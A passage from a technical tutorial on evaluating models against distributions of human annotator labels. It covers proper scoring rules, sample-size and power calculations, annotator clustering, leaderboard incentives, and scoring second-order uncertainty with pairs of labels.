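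6. Use the same $k$ and temperature for every model, with each answer in a new conversation, and publish both settings. The report should also give the number of replies behind each stated distribution, the refusal rate, and whether the Brier loss is the plug-in or the fair version. For a model with the right probabilities on the 70/30 comment, the choice of version changes the expected loss from five answers by 0.084, more than the excess loss of a model that reports 50%.

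## How many items and labels a comparison needs

A strictly proper scoring rule gives the true label distribution the best score only on average, so a worse prediction can score better on a small test by luck. An evaluator comparing two models therefore needs enough labels to make this unlikely, and has to decide how to spread them over items and annotators.

### How often the worse prediction wins

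Suppose one model reports 70% for the 70/30 comment and another reports 80%. If the sampled annotator says yes, their Brier losses are 0.18 and 0.08. If the annotator says no, the losses are 0.98 and 1.28. The 80% model therefore has the lower loss on 70% of single labels. But it wins by only 0.10 and loses by 0.30, so on average its loss is higher by

$$0.3\times0.30-0.7\times0.10=0.02.$$

Now suppose the test has $n$ comments with this split and one label for each. The 80% model wins the test if 0.10 times the number of yes labels is greater than 0.30 times the number of no labels, which means that more than three quarters of the labels are yes. With ten labels, it needs at least eight yeses, and the chance of that is $0.233+0.121+0.028=0.38$. The same binomial calculation gives the other rows:

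| Labels | 80% model wins | Tie | 70% model wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 0 | 30% |
| 10 | 38% | 0 | 62% |
| 100 | 11% | 5% | 84% |
| 1,000 | below 0.1% | below 0.1% | above 99.8% |

To plan a test, the evaluator needs the spread of the difference in loss as well as its average. On each label, the 80% model's loss minus the 70% model's loss is either −0.10 or 0.30. These values are 0.40 apart, so the standard deviation is $0.40\times\sqrt{0.7\times0.3}=0.183$. The *standard error*, the typical error of the average over $n$ independent labels, is $0.183/\sqrt n$.

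A common convention is to declare a difference when the average is more than 1.96 standard errors from zero, because equally good models would produce such a result only 5% of the time. The *power* of a test is the chance that it detects a real difference. For 80% power, the true difference has to be $1.96+0.84=2.80$ standard errors, so

$$n=\left(\frac{2.80\times0.183}{0.02}\right)^2\approx 660.$$

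With 100 labels, the power is about 19%. Log loss would need about 600 labels for 80% power, so changing the scoring rule helps very little here.

For a yes/no item, telling a report $p$ from the true share $q$ by Brier loss takes about $31.4\,q(1-q)/(p-q)^2$ labels. For the 70/30 comment, that is 165 labels if the report is 90% and 2,640 if it is 75%. No number of labels would separate reports of 60% and 80%, because they have the same expected Brier loss.

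### Paired differences

The figure of 660 assumes that the evaluator scores both models on the same labels and calculates the spread of the per-label differences in loss. Much of the noise then cancels, because a "no" label raises both losses. If each model were scored on a separate set of labels, the variance of the difference would be 13 times as large, and the evaluator would need about 8,600 labels per model.

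Evaluators lose the same advantage when they publish a separate margin of error for each model and check whether the ranges overlap. With 660 shared labels and 95% margins, the 70% model scores about 0.42 ± 0.03 and the 80% model about 0.44 ± 0.04. These ranges mostly overlap, but the paired difference is 0.02 ± 0.014, which excludes zero.

If an item has several labels, the evaluator should average the paired differences within the item and then calculate the standard error from the item averages. Treating five labels on one comment as five separate comments usually makes the standard error too small.

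### When one annotator labels many items

Even with one label per item, the labels aren't independent if the same person supplied many of them. Suppose half of the annotators would call 80% of these comments toxic and the other half would call 60% of them toxic. The overall yes share is still 70%, but two labels from the same annotator now have a correlation $\rho$ of $0.01/0.21$, or about 0.048. If each annotator labels $L$ comments, the variance of the average difference is larger by a factor of

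$$1+(L-1)\rho.$$

When each annotator labels 20 comments, the factor is 1.9, so the test needs about 1,260 labels instead of 660. If the same five people label everything, the standard error can't fall below 0.018 however many comments they label, which is too large to reliably detect a difference of 0.02. In this example, 80% power requires at least 32 annotators.

The evaluator can allow for this with a *clustered* standard error. Let $d_j$ be the paired difference on label $j$ and $\bar d$ the average over all $n$ labels. The calculation adds up each annotator's deviations from the average before squaring them:

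$$\mathrm{SE}=\frac1n\sqrt{\sum_{\text{annotators}}\Big(\sum_{j}(d_j-\bar d)\Big)^2},$$

where the inner sum covers one annotator's labels. With fewer than a few dozen annotators, this formula tends to understate the error. It also covers only the case of one label per item. If several people label each item, the evaluator can use a *bootstrap*, which builds thousands of imitation test sets by drawing from the real one with replacement. Each imitation should draw items at random and, separately, draw whole annotators with all their labels.

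Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, measured how a comparison changes when evaluators draw annotators afresh for each item instead of drawing whole annotators, which keeps each person's labels together. They simulated a good model by resampling annotators' answers and a worse one by randomly changing 30% of the resampled answers. They then compared the two models' accuracy using 5,000 labels from DICES, a set of 350 conversations that 123 people all rated for safety. The *p-value*, the probability of a difference at least this large if the models were equally good, was 0.019 with annotators drawn afresh for each conversation and 0.045 with whole annotators.

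On a dataset of social media comments, where the same people labelled batches of 20, the smallest budget that gave a significant difference in accuracy rose from 500 labels to 2,500. The researchers tried only a few budgets, so the true increase could be anywhere from twofold to tenfold. These corrections all require a code that identifies each annotator, and Pandita and colleagues note that public benchmarks often omit such codes.

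### More items or more labels per item

An evaluator who can afford 1,000 labels could collect one on each of 1,000 items or five on each of 200. To compare these plans, split the variance of the paired difference into two parts. The *between-item variance*, $\sigma_b^2$, describes how much the expected difference between the models varies from item to item. The *within-item variance*, $\sigma_w^2$, describes how much the difference on a typical item depends on which annotator answers. With $N$ items and $m$ labels on each, all from different annotators, the average difference has variance

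$$\frac1N\left(\sigma_b^2+\frac{\sigma_w^2}{m}\right).$$

More labels per item reduce only the within-item part, while more items reduce both. If the total number of labels is fixed at $T=Nm$, the variance becomes

$$\frac{m\,\sigma_b^2+\sigma_w^2}{T},$$

which rises with $m$. If items are free, one label per item is therefore the best plan. The only exception is a tie, when the expected difference is the same on every item and all plans are equally good.

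Suppose half of the comments have a yes share of 60% and half have 80%, and the two models still report 70% and 80% for all of them. The 80% model has an expected loss 0.06 higher on the first kind of comment and 0.02 lower on the second, so the average difference is still 0.02. The between-item variance is 0.0016 and the within-item variance is 0.032. For 80% power, the evaluator needs roughly:

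| Labels per comment | Comments | Total labels |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 660 | 660 |
| 3 | 241 | 720 |
| 5 | 157 | 785 |
| 10 | 94 | 940 |
| 100 | 38 | 3,770 |

Collecting a few extra labels per comment wastes little effort here, but collecting a hundred wastes a lot. More is wasted when the models make large errors on different items, because the variance between items is then a larger share of the total.

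Items usually cost something too. Someone has to find them, check them and perhaps license them, and running a large model on each one many times can cost more than a label. Suppose an item costs $c_I$ and a label costs $c_L$. A budget of $C$ pays for $N=C/(c_I+mc_L)$ items, and the variance is

$$\frac1C\left(\sigma_b^2+\frac{\sigma_w^2}{m}\right)(c_I+m\,c_L).$$

After multiplying out the brackets, only two terms depend on $m$: $m\,c_L\sigma_b^2$, which rises with $m$, and $c_I\sigma_w^2/m$, which falls. Their sum is smallest when they are equal, which gives

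$$m^*=\sqrt{\frac{c_I}{c_L}\times\frac{\sigma_w^2}{\sigma_b^2}}.$$

In the example, $\sigma_w^2/\sigma_b^2$ is 20. If a comment costs as much as a label, the best $m$ is about 4.5, and four or five labels per comment give a variance 29% lower than one label would for the same money. If a comment costs as much as five labels, the best $m$ is 10. One label per item is best only when an item costs less than $2\sigma_b^2/\sigma_w^2$ times as much as a label, which here is a tenth of the label's cost. The case for single labels is therefore strong when an evaluator has a large stock of unlabelled items, and much weaker when every item is expensive.

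A pilot study with two labels per item can be used to estimate both variances. Each label gives one paired difference, and half the average squared gap between an item's two differences estimates $\sigma_w^2$. Subtracting half of that estimate from the variance of the item averages gives an estimate of $\sigma_b^2$.

### Labelling twice

*Don't Label Twice* (Dorner and Hardt, 2024) reaches a similar conclusion about accuracy. It considers two yes-or-no classifiers and defines the correct answer to each item as the one that most of the annotator population would give. The evaluator has a fixed total number of labels, collects an odd number per item, and picks the classifier that matches the majority label more often. Dorner and Hardt prove that, if the total is large enough, the evaluator is most likely to pick the better classifier by collecting one label per item.

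A rough calculation shows why. If annotators are correct 70% of the time, the expected gap in measured accuracy between two classifiers is $2\times0.7-1=0.4$ times the true gap. A majority of three is correct 78.4% of the time, which raises this factor by 42%, to 0.568. But collecting three labels per item leaves a third as many items, which raises the standard error by 73%. The full proof is harder because it must compare the actual chances of picking the wrong classifier. The theorem covers only large budgets, but a numerical search over nearly five billion combinations of settings found no exception for small budgets, and Dorner and Hardt conjecture that there is none.

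The theorem assumes that annotators' errors don't favour the worse classifier. If that classifier had trained on part of the test set and learned the annotators' mistakes, single labels could rank it first no matter how many items the test had. Majority labels could restore the right order. Dorner and Hardt also make exceptions for expensive items and for evaluators who need a classifier's exact error rate more than a ranking. Single labels can't give that rate directly, because a perfect classifier would match a random annotator only 70% of the time.

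They leave items with more than two labels as an open problem, since the result might depend on how the evaluator combines the votes. An evaluator who averages a proper loss over individual labels doesn't combine votes, so the variance formula applies to any number of classes. *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) reports a similar pattern in data from human raters, where studies with one rating per document ranked systems more consistently than studies with two ratings per document and half as many documents.

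### Why some studies recommend many raters

In *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?*, Homan, Korn and colleagues (2024) seem to find the opposite. They fitted a simulator to real ratings, generated responses for a pool of annotators and two models, and varied the number of items and responses per item while keeping the total number of responses fixed. For two measures, the absolute error of the average rating and the Wasserstein distance, significance improved with fewer items and more responses per item. They suggest that budgeting for as many as 100 raters per item could be worthwhile. For a third measure, the share of items on which one model is closer than the other, more items worked better.

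The difference arises largely because each model in these simulations also gives $K$ sampled responses per item instead of a stated distribution. Raising $K$ therefore makes both the models' predictions and the annotators' vote shares more precise. The number of sampled responses can matter more than the number of items. If the evaluator scores $k$ sampled answers with the plug-in Brier loss, the 80% model's average disadvantage on the 70/30 comment is $0.02 - 0.10/k$. The two models tie on average with five answers. With fewer, the 80% model wins on average, and adding items would only make the evaluator more confident in the wrong result.

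*Forest vs Tree*, by Pandita, Korn and colleagues, extends the simulations to categorical labels and also favours more responses per item. It finds that 1,000 or fewer responses in total can be enough if each item has more than ten. Neither result applies when a model outputs its predicted distribution and is scored with a strictly proper rule on each label, because extra labels on an item then only reduce the within-item variance.

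### How many annotators ChaosNLI needs

Kohli asked a different question: if the items are fixed, how many annotators per item does a model need to learn from? Kohli trained a language model on vote shares from between 3 and 100 of the ChaosNLI annotators and tested it against all 100. Two of the measures were the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the human votes and the entropy correlation, which shows whether the model is less certain on items that divide people. The percentages give the share of the total improvement over training on majority labels:

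| Annotators per training item | Divergence | Improvement | Entropy correlation | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority label only | 0.232 | 0% | 0.482 | 0% |
| 3 | 0.154 | 81% | 0.569 | 51% |
| 10 | 0.144 | 91% | 0.608 | 74% |
| 20 | 0.140 | 94% | 0.633 | 89% |
| 50 | 0.137 | 98% | 0.648 | 98% |
| 100 | 0.135 | 100% | 0.652 | 100% |

Ten annotators are nearly enough for the divergence, but the entropy correlation needs 20 to 50. Kohli explains that the divergence depends mostly on the share of the most common label, which a few votes estimate fairly well. Entropy also depends on the rarer labels. The pattern also appeared on a larger version of DICES, where three annotators gave 90% of the improvement in divergence but only 62% of the improvement in entropy correlation.

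These figures don't show how to divide a fixed budget between items and labels per item. Going from 3 to 10 annotators more than triples the number of labels, and Kohli didn't test whether labeling new items instead would help more. Kohli also used all 100 votes on each validation item to decide when to stop training, so a project with only ten votes on every item might do worse.

In one of Kohli's checks, entropies calculated from 3 votes per item had a correlation of only 0.44 with entropies calculated from all 100. The correlation was 0.74 with 10 votes and 0.85 with 20. So if a test has 3 votes per item, even a model that predicts the 100-vote entropies exactly would have a correlation of about 0.44 with the test's entropies.

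### When one label per item is not enough

Ranking models by average loss needs only one label per item, but other purposes need more:

| Purpose | Labels per item |
|---|---|
| Ranking models by average loss | 1, or more if items are expensive |
| Measuring the size of a model's excess Brier loss | At least 2 |
| Estimating the variances needed to plan a larger test | At least 2, in a pilot |
| Testing a model's stated uncertainty about the label distribution | At least 2 |
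| Checking whether a model identifies contested items by entropy correlation | About 20 to 50, judging by ChaosNLI |
| Measuring the split on one particular item | About 100 for a standard error below 5 percentage points |

An evaluator can meet these needs with different sets of items. A test could have one label on each of several thousand items for ranking, and more labels on a random few hundred of them for estimating excess loss. Dorner and Hardt also recommend collecting several labels on a small sample before the main test, to check whether the instructions are ambiguous and whether annotators' backgrounds affect their answers.

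### Prizes for first place

Reporting the true split minimizes expected loss, but a developer who only cares about coming first on a leaderboard may do better by reporting something else. Suppose a test has 100 comments with one label each, and ten teams all know that 70% of annotators would say yes to each comment. If every team reports 70%, they all tie, and breaking the tie at random gives each a 10% chance of first place. If one team reports 71%, it wins whenever at least 71 of the labels are yes, which happens 46% of the time. This raises its expected Brier loss by only 0.0002.

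A report of 69% would win about 45% of the time, so the benefit here comes mostly from being different from the other teams. Exaggeration helps more clearly when rivals have different beliefs. *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues, 2021) gives an example with two forecasters, who think the probability of an event is 80% and 90%. If both report honestly, the first wins only if the event doesn't happen, and so expects to win 20% of the time. By reporting more than 90%, the first forecaster would win whenever the event happens, and so would expect to win 80% of the time.

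Lichtendahl and Winkler analysed this kind of contest in 2007. Witkowski and colleagues describe the 2007 model as having two forecasters, who each care partly about a proper score and partly about a bonus for beating the other. Forecasters who want to improve their rank typically report more extreme probabilities than they believe.

Andrew Landgraf did this when he won a 2017 contest on Kaggle, a site for machine-learning competitions, to predict the results of US college basketball games. In an interview, he described modelling both the games and the other entrants' likely submissions, then searching for the entry with the best chance of finishing in the top five. Even when no developer tries to do this, if many teams submit models to a small test, the winner will often be one whose errors happened to match the labels.

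Witkowski and colleagues prove that no contest with a fixed rule for choosing the winner can make honesty strictly the best policy. For any set of labels, such a rule can only pick one of the entrants, while each entrant can choose among infinitely many reports, so some changes to a report can't affect who wins. Their alternative is a lottery. With $n$ entrants, each starts with a chance of $1/n$, which the organiser adjusts according to performance. For a yes/no item and the Brier loss, entrant $i$ wins with probability

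$$\frac1n+\frac1n\left(\frac{\text{average loss of the others}-\text{loss of }i}{2}\right).$$

The entrants' chances of winning always add up to one, and each entrant's chance falls linearly as its loss rises. Reporting the true split therefore gives an entrant its best chance of winning, whatever the others do.

Under this lottery, however, the best entrant wins only slightly more often than the others. Between the 70% model and the 80% model, the 70% model wins 50.5% of the time. With ten entrants, none can have more than a 20% chance of winning. Adding items doesn't help, because the organiser averages each entrant's chance over all the items.

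A second version runs a separate lottery for each item and gives the prize to whoever wins the most. As the number of items grows, the best entrant becomes almost certain to win, but the lotteries add a lot of noise. The organiser would need about 7,100 comments for an 80% chance of picking the 70% model over the 80% model, whereas comparing average losses directly would need about 60 if both teams reported honestly. Honest reporting is the best strategy in this version only if what entrants learn about one item gives them no information about the others, which is doubtful when the same few annotators label everything. Both versions require a bounded scoring rule, so organisers can't use log loss.

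Organisers can also pay every entrant according to its score, which keeps the original incentive to be honest. Witkowski and colleagues point out that many small payments are more trouble to make and attract less publicity than one large prize. Lichtendahl and Winkler instead recommend encouraging forecasters to cooperate, which is hard to combine with a public leaderboard.

A simpler partial remedy is to give a share of first place to every model whose loss isn't significantly higher than the leader's. On a test with 100 labels, the 70% model would lose its share to the 80% model well under 1% of the time, so its developer would have little reason to exaggerate. But the 80% model would usually get a share too, since a test of that size detects the difference only about one time in five. A test with 660 labels would exclude the 80% model about four times in five.

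## Scoring a model's uncertainty about the label distribution

Two models can both report 70/30 for a comment but differ in second-order uncertainty. One may have strong evidence for that split, while the other thinks 90/10 and 50/50 are equally likely. An evaluator might want each model to state its *second-order belief*, the probability it gives to each possible label distribution, and to get its best score by stating that belief honestly. No scoring rule is strictly proper for second-order beliefs when each item has only one label. With two independent labels per item, an evaluator can tell the two models' beliefs apart, but only over many items.

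### Why one label is not enough

Let $A$ be a model's actual belief about the yes share $a$, and let $B$ be the belief it reports. An evaluator can choose any formula for the loss $L(B,k)$ when the sampled label is $k$. The loss that the model expects is

$$\mathbb{E}_{a\sim A}\big[a\,L(B,\text{yes})+(1-a)\,L(B,\text{no})\big]=\bar a\,L(B,\text{yes})+(1-\bar a)\,L(B,\text{no}),$$

where $\bar a$ is the mean of $A$. The spread of $A$ has dropped out, because the expression inside the brackets is linear in $a$. With more than two labels, the mean probability of each label takes the place of $\bar a$.

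Both models have a mean of 70%, so they expect the same loss from any given report. Write $S$ for the sure belief and $U$ for the unsure one. Under a strictly proper rule, the sure model would need a lower expected loss from reporting $S$, so

$$0.7\,L(S,\text{yes})+0.3\,L(S,\text{no})\;<\;0.7\,L(U,\text{yes})+0.3\,L(U,\text{no}).$$

The unsure model would need the reverse inequality. The two inequalities can't both hold, so no scoring rule that uses single labels can be strictly proper for second-order beliefs.

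The problem lies in the data as well as the scoring. Suppose people split 70/30 between yes and no on each of a thousand comments. On another thousand, they split 90/10 on half and 50/50 on the other half, and nothing in the text shows which are which. With one random label per comment, both sets look like a thousand independent draws with a 70% chance of yes, so no statistical test could distinguish them.

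The Brier loss on the mean of the reported belief is still proper, but not strictly proper, because every belief with the same mean gets the same loss.

### Losses that reward the wrong amount of uncertainty

Several methods for training neural networks nevertheless score second-order beliefs against single labels. *Pitfalls of Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification Through Loss Minimisation* (Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2022) showed that the losses proposed up to then do not reward a model for representing its uncertainty faithfully. The same researchers looked for a general result in *On Second-Order Scoring Rules for Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification* (2023).

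One common approach draws a distribution from the reported belief, calculates its Brier loss, and averages over many draws. If the unsure model reports its actual belief, half the draws have a yes share of 90% and half have 50%. When the mean yes share is 70%, both kinds of draw have an expected loss of 0.50, so the average is also 0.50. If the model instead reports certainty that the share is 70%, its expected loss is 0.42, so leaving out its uncertainty lowers its expected loss by 0.08.

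The extra 0.08 is twice the variance of the reported yes share ($0.2^2=0.04$). It also equals the unsure model's expected excess loss from predicting 70%, since the prediction will be 20 percentage points off either way. *Uncertainty Quantification for Machine Learning* (2025) shows that, for any strictly proper rule, this expected excess loss is zero only when the belief is concentrated on one distribution, and that it never falls when the belief spreads out around the same mean. These properties make it a sensible measure of second-order uncertainty, but if a loss adds this amount to the score of any model that reports such uncertainty, every model does best by reporting certainty.

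To prevent this, developers often add a penalty equal to $\lambda$ times the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the reported belief and a uniform belief, which treats all label distributions as equally likely. The width that minimizes the total loss then depends on $\lambda$, not on the model's actual uncertainty. For a roughly bell-shaped belief about a yes share, with variance $v$, the averaged Brier loss contributes $2v$ and the penalty contributes about $-\tfrac{\lambda}{2}\ln v$ plus a constant, so the sum is smallest at about $v=\lambda/4$. With $\lambda=0.04$, the best report has a standard deviation of about 10 percentage points. That is too wide for the sure model and too narrow for the unsure one, whose true standard deviation is 20 points.

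The 2023 theorem covers both directions. It states that no loss based on a single label can be proper if it meets either of two conditions:

- The loss changes almost continuously with the belief, and one belief has a lower loss than another on a label exactly when its mean gives that label a higher probability. Bengs and colleagues associate this condition with reports that are too narrow.
- Some belief has a lower loss on a label than another belief that gives the label a higher mean probability, and its losses on the remaining labels, measured relative to that label and added up, are no higher. A strong penalty on narrow beliefs can have this effect, which leads to reports that are too wide.

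With two labels, the condition about wide reports implies that one belief has a lower loss than the other whichever label is sampled. A model that holds the belief with the higher loss would then always lower its loss by reporting the other, so the loss can't be proper.

The condition about narrow reports rules out less than the theorem states. With two labels, the Brier loss on the belief's mean satisfies the condition but is still proper. The proof needs a belief whose mean $m$ is below a certain bound, but for this loss the bound is $m/2$, so no such belief exists. We can still conclude from the two models that single labels allow no *strictly* proper rule.

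Hoarau (2026), in *Can we trust our models?*, proposes a way to check second-order beliefs with single labels. The evaluator groups the items for which a model reports the same belief and checks whether the share of yes labels in each group equals the belief's mean. This can detect, for example, a model whose beliefs for two groups both have a mean of 70%, when only 60% of the labels in the group with the wider belief are yes.

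A model can pass even if the spread of its belief is wrong. On comments that all split 70/30, the sure and unsure models both pass. A model that halved the spread of all its beliefs but kept their means would also pass. Hoarau proves that when a model passes, the spread of its belief adds no information about the label beyond the mean. This is also why single labels can't check the spread.

### What a second label adds

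Now suppose the evaluator asks two random annotators to label each comment independently. If the yes share is $a$, both say yes with probability $a^2$, which is not linear in $a$. Averaging $a^2$ over the unsure model's distribution gives $(0.9^2+0.5^2)/2=0.53$, while the sure model's prediction gives $0.7^2=0.49$.

| Answers of two annotators | Sure model | Unsure model |
|---|---|---|
| Both yes | 0.49 | 0.53 |
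| One yes, one no | 0.42 | 0.34 |
| Both no | 0.09 | 0.13 |
| Agreement (both yes or both no) | 0.58 | 0.66 |

The unsure model predicts more agreement because comments with a 90/10 split raise agreement more than comments with an even split lower it.

The pair of answers is an ordinary outcome with three possible values, so the evaluator can score predictions of it with an ordinary strictly proper rule. These are the expected Brier losses over the three values:

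| | Reports the sure model's pair prediction | Reports the unsure model's pair prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Sure model | 0.575 | 0.585 |
| Unsure model | 0.596 | 0.587 |

Each model now does best by reporting honestly. The difference in expected score is only about 0.01, so the evaluator needs many items. A simpler check is to compare the observed rate of agreement with the 58% that the sure model predicts. If the true rate is 66%, detecting the gap with 80% power takes about 290 pairs.

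The pair loss rewards a model for reporting its uncertainty instead of hiding it, and rewards it more for reducing that uncertainty. When annotators split 90/10 on half the comments and 50/50 on the other half, the unsure model's honest report has an average loss of 0.587. A model that could tell the two kinds of comment apart and predicted each split correctly would average 0.468.

Pairs reveal the belief's *second moments*, which are averages of products of two label shares. For a yes/no item, the chance of two yeses is the average of $a^2$. Subtracting the square of the mean gives the variance, here $0.53-0.49=0.04$. With more than two label categories, pairs also reveal covariances, which show, for example, whether items with higher entailment shares tend to have lower neutral shares.

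Two labels per item can't distinguish beliefs with the same mean and variance. Suppose a third model gives an 80% probability to a yes share of 80% and a 20% probability to a yes share of 30%. Its mean is 70% and its variance is 0.04, so it predicts the same pairs as the unsure model. Three labels separate them, because the unsure model gives a 20.1% probability to exactly one yes out of three, and the third model gives it 16.5%. In general, $k$ labels per item identify the averages of $a, a^2,\dots,a^k$, where $a$ is the yes share.

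### Training a model to predict pairs

Johnson, Tarlow and colleagues (2024), in *Experts Don't Cheat*, turned this into a training method. The title refers to a student who looks at someone else's answer before giving their own. If a model already knows how people split, seeing one annotator's answer doesn't help it predict the next. The sure model's prediction stays at 70%. The unsure model should raise its prediction after a yes to $0.53/0.70$, or 75.7%, because the answer makes the 90% share more likely. Multiplying this rise by the original probability recovers the variance:

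$$0.70\times(0.757-0.70)=0.04.$$

Johnson and colleagues define when such a variance is correct by considering all the items that a model treats alike. The model is *second-order calibrated* if its prediction is the average of those items' label distributions, and its stated variances and covariances match how the distributions actually vary around that average. They prove that second-order calibration is equivalent to ordinary calibration on pairs of labels. A developer can therefore train a model to predict two labels jointly with log loss and calculate its second-order uncertainty from its joint predictions.

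They tested the method on CIFAR-10H. They first trained all the models on another relabelling of CIFAR-10, which had three annotators per training image. They then used 5,000 of the CIFAR-10H images for further training and validation, and the other 5,000 for testing. The pair models had 100 outputs, one for each ordered pair of the ten categories. They trained the other methods on the same two labels per image as separate examples, so any advantage of the pair models came from keeping the labels together.

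The table compares each model's predicted variance with the squared distance between its predictions and the vote shares, both summed over the ten categories. In the harder version, the researchers added categories and scrambled the centre of each image.

| Method | Stated | Actual | Stated, harder version | Actual, harder version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble of eight networks | 0.014 | 0.053 | 0.014 | 0.148 |
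| Evidential deep learning | 0.053 | 0.430 | 0.031 | 0.418 |
| Epinet | 0.015 | 0.071 | 0.087 | 0.163 |
| Pair prediction, standard network | 0.052 | 0.068 | 0.134 | 0.154 |
| Pair prediction, SNGP network | 0.054 | 0.052 | 0.153 | 0.150 |

An ensemble measures uncertainty by how much its separately trained networks disagree. Here its actual error nearly tripled in the harder version, but its stated error didn't change. Disagreement can't reveal a mistake that all the networks share. *Position* (2025), a paper on the limits of such methods, lists five sources of second-order uncertainty, including estimation bias and the error that remains when a model can't represent the truth.

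Evidential deep learning trains on single labels with the kind of loss that Bengs and colleagues criticise. Epinet adds a small network with a random input and measures how much the predictions vary as that input changes. SNGP replaces the network's last layer with an approximate Gaussian process, a statistical model that is usually less certain far from its training data. SNGP's own variance estimate was only 0.005 when the actual error was 0.052, so the improvement came from the pair training.

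Matching averages could hide errors that cancel out, so Johnson and colleagues also compared the models' estimates with the actual values within 100 groups of predictions. The average gap, summed over categories, was 0.009 for pair prediction with SNGP and 0.039 for the ensemble, the best of the other methods. The pair models sometimes overfit and produced negative variances, which are impossible, so the researchers added a penalty to discourage this.

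An evaluator doesn't have to train a model on pairs to check it with them. For a yes/no item, write the two labels as $y_1$ and $y_2$, with 1 for yes and 0 for no. If the model reports $p$ and the true yes share is $a$, independence gives

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(y_1-p)(y_2-p)\big]=(a-p)^2.$$

When the reported probability of yes is 70%, the product is 0.09 after two yeses, −0.21 after one of each and 0.49 after two noes. It averages zero on comments that split 70/30, and 0.04 on an equal mixture of comments that split 90/10 and 50/50. With two labels per comment, the product is half of Mimori and colleagues' estimate of the excess Brier loss. The evaluator can compare the average product with the model's reported variance.

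Johnson and colleagues use the same product to correct a model that misstates its variance. They divide the product by the stated variance for each pair in a held-out set, find an upper limit for the average ratio, and widen the model's error margins accordingly. The guarantee needs no assumptions about how label distributions depend on the items, but the margins are wide. If a calibrated model has a standard deviation of 2 percentage points, the formula guarantees only that at least 95% of items are within 9 points of the prediction. If the standard deviation is 20 points, the 95% margin is 89 points, too wide to be useful.

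The method also works when nobody could list all the possible answers. Johnson and colleagues trained a small language model on true statements about the digits of π, where many different replies to the same question are correct. They divided the probability the model gave a reply by the probability it gave the same reply after being shown it as someone else's answer. For digit 2,506, which the model had not learned, this ratio was about 0.1 for the reply "That's spelled S E V E N". Filtering replies by the ratio removed false statements at least as well as the other filters they tried. A calibrated model's ratio can never exceed 1, but this model's exceeded 10,000 on rare malformed replies.

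### More than two labels

*Provable Uncertainty Decomposition via Higher-Order Calibration* (Ahdritz, Gollakota and colleagues, 2024) extends the idea to any number of labels. Its example is a model that gives an X-ray a 50% chance of showing a bone that needs a cast. Either every such scan is ambiguous, or half clearly need a cast and half clearly don't. One doctor's opinion per scan gives an even split in both cases. With two independent opinions per scan, the doctors disagree on half of the ambiguous scans but never on the clear ones.

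Ahdritz and colleagues call a model *higher-order calibrated* if its stated belief matches the actual spread of label distributions among the items that receive that belief. Matching the distribution of $k$ votes is a weaker condition that an evaluator can test. They prove that this condition gives the first $k$ moments for yes/no items, and that it approaches the full condition as $k$ grows. For yes/no items the remaining error is at most $1/\sqrt{k}$ on a scale from 0 to 2, so guaranteeing an error of at most 0.1 takes 100 labels per item.

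Their simplest method needs no retraining. The developer groups items by an existing classifier's prediction, collects $k$ labels for each item in a calibration set, and uses the group's collection of vote shares as the belief for every new item in that group. By their bound, about 1,000 items per group are enough to get within 0.1 of the true distribution of $k$ votes with 95% probability when labels are yes/no and $k=2$. With ten categories and $k=5$, the number rises to about 280,000. Fewer items may also be enough, and the experiments used far fewer.

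One experiment used FER+, a set of about 36,000 photographs of faces for which ten annotators each chose an emotion. The researchers measured how far a model's estimate of the average entropy of the votes was from the actual average, which was about 0.6. They compared the grouping method with training a network to predict the votes directly:

| Labels per image | Error with grouping | Error with direct training |
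|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.349 | 0.418 |
| 3 | 0.217 | 0.369 |
| 4 | 0.139 | 0.355 |
| 10 | 0.041 | not tested |

Direct training needs a separate output for every possible way the votes can be split, and four votes among ten emotions can already be split in 715 ways. The two methods may group the images differently, so the comparison is not exact.

Part of the improvement from two labels to ten comes from how it was measured. The grouping method treats the shares of $k$ votes as label distributions, so it underestimates entropy when $k$ is small. For two votes on the 70/30 comment, the average estimated entropy is 0.29 instead of 0.61. With ten labels per image, the method uses as many votes as the reference does, so this source of error disappears.

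On CIFAR-10H, the error fell from 0.307 with two labels to 0.026 with fifty, while an ensemble's error was 0.308. Errors as large as 0.3 are hard to reconcile with the average entropy of 0.17 that the paper reports for these images, so the downward trend is more informative than the individual values.

Two labels per item can work better than these figures suggest if the evaluator measures disagreement differently. The probability that two annotators disagree about a yes/no item is $2a(1-a)$, which depends only on $a$ and $a^2$. Ahdritz and colleagues prove that two labels per item are enough to estimate the average of this probability over a group. Estimating average entropy takes more labels per item because entropy contains a logarithm.

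### Predicting when medical experts will disagree

A hospital might use the probability that two experts disagree to decide which cases need a second opinion. Mimori and colleagues score predictions of this probability directly. The outcome is 1 if the two experts' labels differ and 0 if they match, and the loss is the squared difference between the outcome and the predicted probability. If more than two experts labeled an image, the evaluator can use every pair of labels.

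An ordinary classifier gives no separate prediction of disagreement. Calculating one from its class probabilities $f_k$ as $1-\sum_k f_k^2$ assumes that the classifier is sure of the split. For a 70/30 prediction this gives 42%, but the unsure model should say 34%. Mimori and colleagues keep the classifier's probabilities as the mean of a belief and train a small addition to the network to output its concentration $\alpha$, which is higher when the classifier is surer. They assume that the belief has a standard shape, the Dirichlet distribution. The predicted probability of disagreement is then

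$$\frac{\alpha}{\alpha+1}\Big(1-\sum_k f_k^2\Big).$$

An $\alpha$ of 4.25 gives the unsure model's 34%. The same $\alpha$ determines how far the prediction should move after an expert labels the case. After a yes, the new probability is $(4.25\times0.7+1)/5.25$, or 75.7%, as in the pair calculation. After a no, it is 56.7%.

The researchers tested this on more than 90,000 images of blood cells from 499 patients with myelodysplastic syndrome, a bone marrow disease. On average, 5.67 medical technologists had sorted each cell into one of 22 types. The researchers trained the classifier on one label per image and used multiple labels only to fit $\alpha$ and test the results.

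| Method | Calibration error for disagreement | Excess Brier loss before an expert's label | Excess Brier loss after it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier alone | 0.063 | – | – |
| Classifier with fitted $\alpha$ | 0.041 | 0.0435 | 0.0354 |
| Classifier with temperature scaling and fitted $\alpha$ | 0.026 | 0.0430 | 0.0352 |
| Random dropout | 0.056 | 0.0437 | 0.0440 |
| Altered copies of the image | 0.049 | 0.0378 | 0.0382 |

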